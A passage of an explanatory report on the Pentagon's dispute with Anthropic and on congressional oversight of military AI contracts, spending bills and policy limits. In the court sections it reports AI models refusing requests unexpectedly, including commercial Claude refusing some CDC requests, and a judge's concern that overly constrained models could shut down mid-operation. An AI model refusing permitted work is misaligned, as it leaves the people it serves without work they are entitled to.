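On sabotage, Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic but struck down the much wider ban. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory for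 the company.

In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, left the § 4713 designation in force while the challenge to it continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) excerpts the order. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

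At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely and asked about the model's unpredictability. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main problem was trust and the prospect of "new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). In September, Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

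The appeals court did not overturn Lin's ruling, which concerned a different law and falls under a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. But the two courts' reasoning is hard to reconcile. Katsas's concern applies even if Anthropic has no remote access, because a model's tendency to refuse is built in before delivery. The California case included an example, in which the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But every company's model can refuse unexpectedly, and the two limits in dispute were contract terms that could not shut anything down. Unpredictability is a stronger reason to test models carefully than to exclude one supplier.

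The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the other case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At that point, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from purchases covered by § 4713, but Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business.

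### Replacing Claude

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The company said it had secured limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon appeared to have accepted terms from OpenAI that it had refused Anthropic.

The published terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* mostly commit the Pentagon to following rules that already bind it. The terms on autonomous systems refer to an existing Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing. The surveillance terms prohibit "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders. The Intercept concluded that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. A few days later, after a public backlash, OpenAI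 and the Pentagon agreed to add protections against domestic surveillance, though they had not formally signed them when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared. OpenAI now says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. The full text is not public, so outsiders cannot check how firm those limits are.

Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements for classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced such agreements with seven companies, and it later added an eighth. Having several suppliers makes the department less dependent on any one of them, and weakens the bargaining position of any company that asks for limits its competitors have not requested.

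GenAI.mil, the portal where the dispute began, at first offered Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2026 and also arranged to offer xAI's Grok. The portal is for everyday unclassified work, so a model's presence there is weak evidence about its role in military operations.

Removing Claude was less straightforward than the announcements implied. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers in the California case argued that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. In April, news reports cited by the district court described the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

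### Testing and actual use

The California case also produced some of the few public details about how the Pentagon tests these models. Before the department approves a new version of Claude, it and outside cloud providers run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not contest. It is reassuring about who does the testing, but it includes no scores or pass marks and covers only Claude.

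The contracts record what a company promised to deliver and what the Pentagon may do with it, but they are a poor guide to what happens after approval. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

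Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov gives them, so its chief executive may have had no way to find out.

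## What spending bills and congressional questions show

Congress can ask the Pentagon for information that the AI companies cannot get themselves, and it can withhold money until the Pentagon answers. In its fiscal 2026 bill, the House Defense Appropriations Subcommittee had little chance to do either with the four frontier AI contracts. Its parent committee filed the report on the bill on 16 June 2025, four weeks before the CDAO announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Ken Calvert brought the bill to the House floor on 16 July, two days after the announcement (Congressional Record, 2025).

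AI appears only once in the table of contents of the House Appropriations Committee's report, in the heading for an Army research programme. Even the report's funding tables might not match what the CDAO received, because Congress later changed the totals. The committee's bill provided $832 billion, and the final act, division A of Public Law 119-75, provided about $838 billion, judging by the increase that the committee's Democrats calculated for the following year.

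The fiscal 2027 bill deals with AI more directly, though mostly as a way to save money.

### The $1 billion cut

Section 8144 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9495* (2026), the fiscal 2027 defence spending bill, cuts the total appropriation by $1 billion "to reflect savings resulting from business process modernization and the deployment of artificial intelligence". The department would lose the $1 billion even if AI saved nothing, and would keep any savings above that amount.

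The section's only other sentence exempts money for the salaries and expenses of civil servants. This is odd, because the most obvious saving from an office chatbot is staff time. The department would have to find the money elsewhere, for example in contracts, equipment or research. Military pay is not protected, because the legal definition of the civil service excludes the uniformed services.

House Appropriations Committee Democrats object that Section 8144 lets Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "arbitrarily cut $1 billion from across the Department of Defense" without consulting Congress. They also call the assumption of AI savings false. The first objection is partly overstated, because the cut is mandatory and Congress would set the amount. But the Democrats have a point that Hegseth could choose where the cut falls, since the section specifies no account or programme and does not require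 equal cuts across the department. It also does not require a report on what the department cut.

The Republican majority has said little to defend the provision. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) doesn't mention the cut. It says the bill advances a presidential order on AI innovation, and lists $250 million for modernising the department's financial systems. The committee's report on the 2026 bill is a better guide to its thinking. The report presented "legislating funding reductions and efficiencies" as a way to turn the administration's cost-cutting into real budget savings.

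There is a reasonable case for the cut. Time saved by software often gets absorbed by other work, and a smaller budget forces managers to turn some of it into financial savings. Congress has also made similar cuts in past defence bills to reflect cheap fuel or favourable exchange rates. But fuel prices are easy to check, while the Pentagon has not published a measured saving from generative AI.

The size of the cut looks very different depending on the comparison:

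| Compared with | Amount | The $1 billion cut is |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fiscal 2027 bill | $1,072,210,299,000 | about 0.09% of it |
| Combined ceiling of the four AI contracts | $800 million | 1.25 times as much |
| Money committed to OpenAI at signing | $1,999,998 | about 500 times as much |

The bill therefore assumes that one year's savings will exceed the most the Pentagon could pay the four companies under their original agreements. The savings could be that large because the section also counts business modernisation and every other AI system in the department, but the four contracts are unlikely to account for much of the total.

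### Money with conditions

The bill sets stricter conditions on other Pentagon technology spending. Section 8151 provides $5.25 billion for computers, storage and network equipment on the department's own premises. The department may not spend any of it until 30 days after giving the House and Senate appropriations committees a detailed plan. It also may not use the money for chips from certain Chinese manufacturers, even if it has a waiver from the general ban on buying them.

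The section doesn't mention AI, but Task Force Lima had found that a shortage of computing power was holding back the most advanced generative AI projects. The administration had also requested $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. It wanted all of it through reconciliation, outside the appropriators' control. The committee may have put some of the same computing into the regular bill, where it can set conditions, but the section does not make that connection.

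Two other sections hold back money for up to 15 days after the Pentagon delivers a spending plan. One covers equipment that the Defense Innovation Unit, the CDAO's partner in the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, sends to the forces. The other covers the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which the committee provided $1 billion, and a task force on small enemy drones, for which it provided $1.4 billion. Sections 8114 to 8161, the last 48 in the bill, contain no comparable condition for the CDAO and mention artificial intelligence only once, in the savings cut.

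Section 8143 is not specific to AI, but it may be the most useful provision for following the AI contracts. It would require the Pentagon to report "financial management and contracting details" for every project in its unclassified research accounts. The first report would be due 180 days after the bill became law, with another at least every 60 days. Depending on how the department interpreted "details", the committees might be able to see how much it had committed to each AI company. The section does not require the Pentagon to publish the reports.

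Reconciliation money is harder to follow. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration requested it for AI, among other priorities, in fiscal 2027. The House committee's report called the use of two separate bills for munitions purchases "risky and uncoordinated", and the same objection would apply to computing. Yet the committee voted 32 to 27 against an amendment by Rosa DeLauro, its senior Democrat, to place the $152 billion in defence money from the 2025 reconciliation act under the usual appropriations controls. Section 8129 keeps weaker supervision, requiring a detailed breakdown of that money each year and a report on the remaining balances each quarter.

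### An amendment that "stifled AI innovation"

The full House Appropriations Committee spent almost eight hours on the bill on 24 June 2026. It adopted two packages of amendments, both from Calvert, and rejected every amendment the Democrats offered, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators approve $1T defense bill, adopt 'War Department' renaming* (2026). The committee said afterwards that one of the rejected amendments would have "stifled AI innovation and weakened America's competitive edge".

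The committee's announcement does not give the amendment's sponsor, text or vote. Breaking Defense describes six of the rejected amendments, none of them about AI. The Republicans' label for the amendment also reveals little about its content, judging by their labels for amendments whose content is known. They listed DeLauro's proposal on reconciliation money as one that "inappropriately merged separate legislative processes". They listed another as curtailing the defense secretary's ability to travel. It would have restricted Hegseth's travel money until the department explained why it had removed officers from consideration for promotion to general.

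The AI amendment could have been a ban on some use of AI, or only a request for a report. If the committee held a recorded vote, House rules require the result to appear in House Report 119-715, which accompanies the bill. A voice vote, which the committee used to reject a cut to the Navy's new battleship, would leave no record of how each member voted.

AI depends on data centres, and the committee did add language requiring scrutiny of those proposed for military bases, according to Picon (2026) in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*.

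After the 34–27 vote, the bill went onto the Union Calendar, the list of spending bills waiting for the House floor. It was still there in mid-August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9495 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). The trade magazine JED's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) had predicted stopgap funding until after the November elections, and Congress passed it. Full-year funding was still unsettled on 3 December, so neither the $1 billion cut nor the new conditions were in force. Unfinished bills expire when a new Congress meets, so if the provisions are not law by 3 January 2027, the new Democratic majority will decide whether to revive them.

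### Questions about the contracts

Neither party's account of the fiscal 2027 bill mentions the four companies' contracts or quotes a subcommittee member asking about them. The most persistent public questions have come from the Senate, where Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, has written to the Pentagon about the xAI award, the treatment of Anthropic and the agreements for classified networks.

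In her first letter, in September 2025, Warren asked Hegseth why the department had chosen xAI, since its chatbot, Grok, had produced antisemitic posts that July, days before the award. She was also concerned that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, might have gained an unfair advantage from access to government data while leading the administration's cost-cutting effort. Testing could show whether Grok is reliable enough for military work, but finding out whether Musk's position helped the company would require the records of how the Pentagon chose its suppliers.

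On 23 March 2026, about three weeks after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Warren wrote that the decision looked like retaliation. The judge in the California case later ruled the same way. Emil Michael, who oversees the CDAO, said the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

Warren's letter of 6 July 2026 turned to the agreements for classified networks, where the public knows least about what the companies have accepted.

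The Pentagon does not have to answer a letter from one senator. A committee can call officials to testify, issue a subpoena or withhold money, but the majority normally controls those decisions. Warren was in the minority when she wrote all three letters. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a committee could then ask the same questions and use those powers to get answers.

### Limits and reports in the policy bills

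The annual defence policy acts have done more than the spending bills to set rules for AI. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to create a team to develop a common method for assessing AI models. It also required a steering committee to study more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence.

The House Armed Services Committee's policy bill for fiscal 2027 includes a programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The committee approved the bill 44 to 12, with only Democrats opposed, MeriTalk reported. The programme could show Congress how the models perform once they are in use, which is one of the larger gaps in what it knows. How much it would reveal depends on what counts as an incident. A leak of sensitive data would obviously count, but a confident but wrong summary might never reach the person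 responsible for reporting it.

Section 1512 of the House bill would also help the Pentagon move faster by requiring the CDAO to create a framework for quickly approving, securing and governing models on department-wide AI platforms, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This addresses Task Force Lima's complaint about the approval rules. Another provision would require guidelines for AI that helps plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Its scope goes well beyond weapons that choose their own targets and would include a language model that helps write a target list for a human commander, which is closer to how the military has reportedly used Claude.

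The Senate's draft goes further. It would ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and ban using it to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). These bans closely match the subjects of the two limits that Anthropic refused to give up, but their terms differ. The monitoring ban looks broader than Anthropic's limit, which concerned *mass* surveillance of Americans. The lethal force provision looks weaker than Anthropic's because it would allow autonomous weapons as long as the level of human judgment is "appropriate".

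That phrase already appears in the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. Putting it into law would still matter, because the department can rewrite a directive without Congress. In June 2026 a presidential memo ordered the Pentagon to update that policy within 90 days and told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI's published terms on autonomous systems also refer to the directive, so changing it could affect what a company's contract means in practice.

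### Would conditions slow the Pentagon down?

Supporters of tighter conditions can point to the Anthropic dispute, which was largely about whether existing law sets strong enough limits. If Congress sets the limits, they apply to every supplier, so no company loses business to a competitor by asking for them. Having Congress set them also answers the Pentagon's best argument against Anthropic, that a private company should not decide how the military operates.

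Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that shows how such a limit might work. It would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if the police did it, or that would violate the Privacy Act. The restriction covers buying, developing and operating a system, so the department could not avoid it by building its own model. The defense secretary would also have to certify to Congress that the prohibitions still suited current risks, and recommend any changes. This requirement partly answers the objection that a fixed rule will soon be out of date.

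Opponents worry about delay, and Task Force Lima's findings partly support them. A model that takes a year to approve may be obsolete when it arrives. A badly drafted prohibition could also stop useful work. For instance, depending on how the final text defines "monitoring", a ban on monitoring people in the United States might make lawyers hesitate over software that looks for intruders on the Pentagon's own networks.

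But some kinds of condition are much more burdensome than others. An incident report comes after a system is in use, so it need not delay anything. A spending plan delays the money by a few weeks, and House Republicans accepted that delay for drones, computing and the Defense Innovation Unit in the same bill. A similar plan for the CDAO's generative AI money probably wouldn't do much more harm. Prohibitions on particular uses are a more serious constraint and must be justified by the danger of the use itself.

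### Closed sessions and classified annexes

Some oversight may already be happening in private. Members may have asked about military uses of AI in the subcommittee's classified sessions. The House Appropriations Committee's 2026 report also has a classified annex, which can contain funding decisions that do not appear in the public tables.

Section 8143 would require reports every 60 days, but they would cover only unclassified accounts. This limit matters more as generative AI moves onto classified networks, because the committees would need separate briefings to follow any AI work that the Pentagon pays for from classified accounts.
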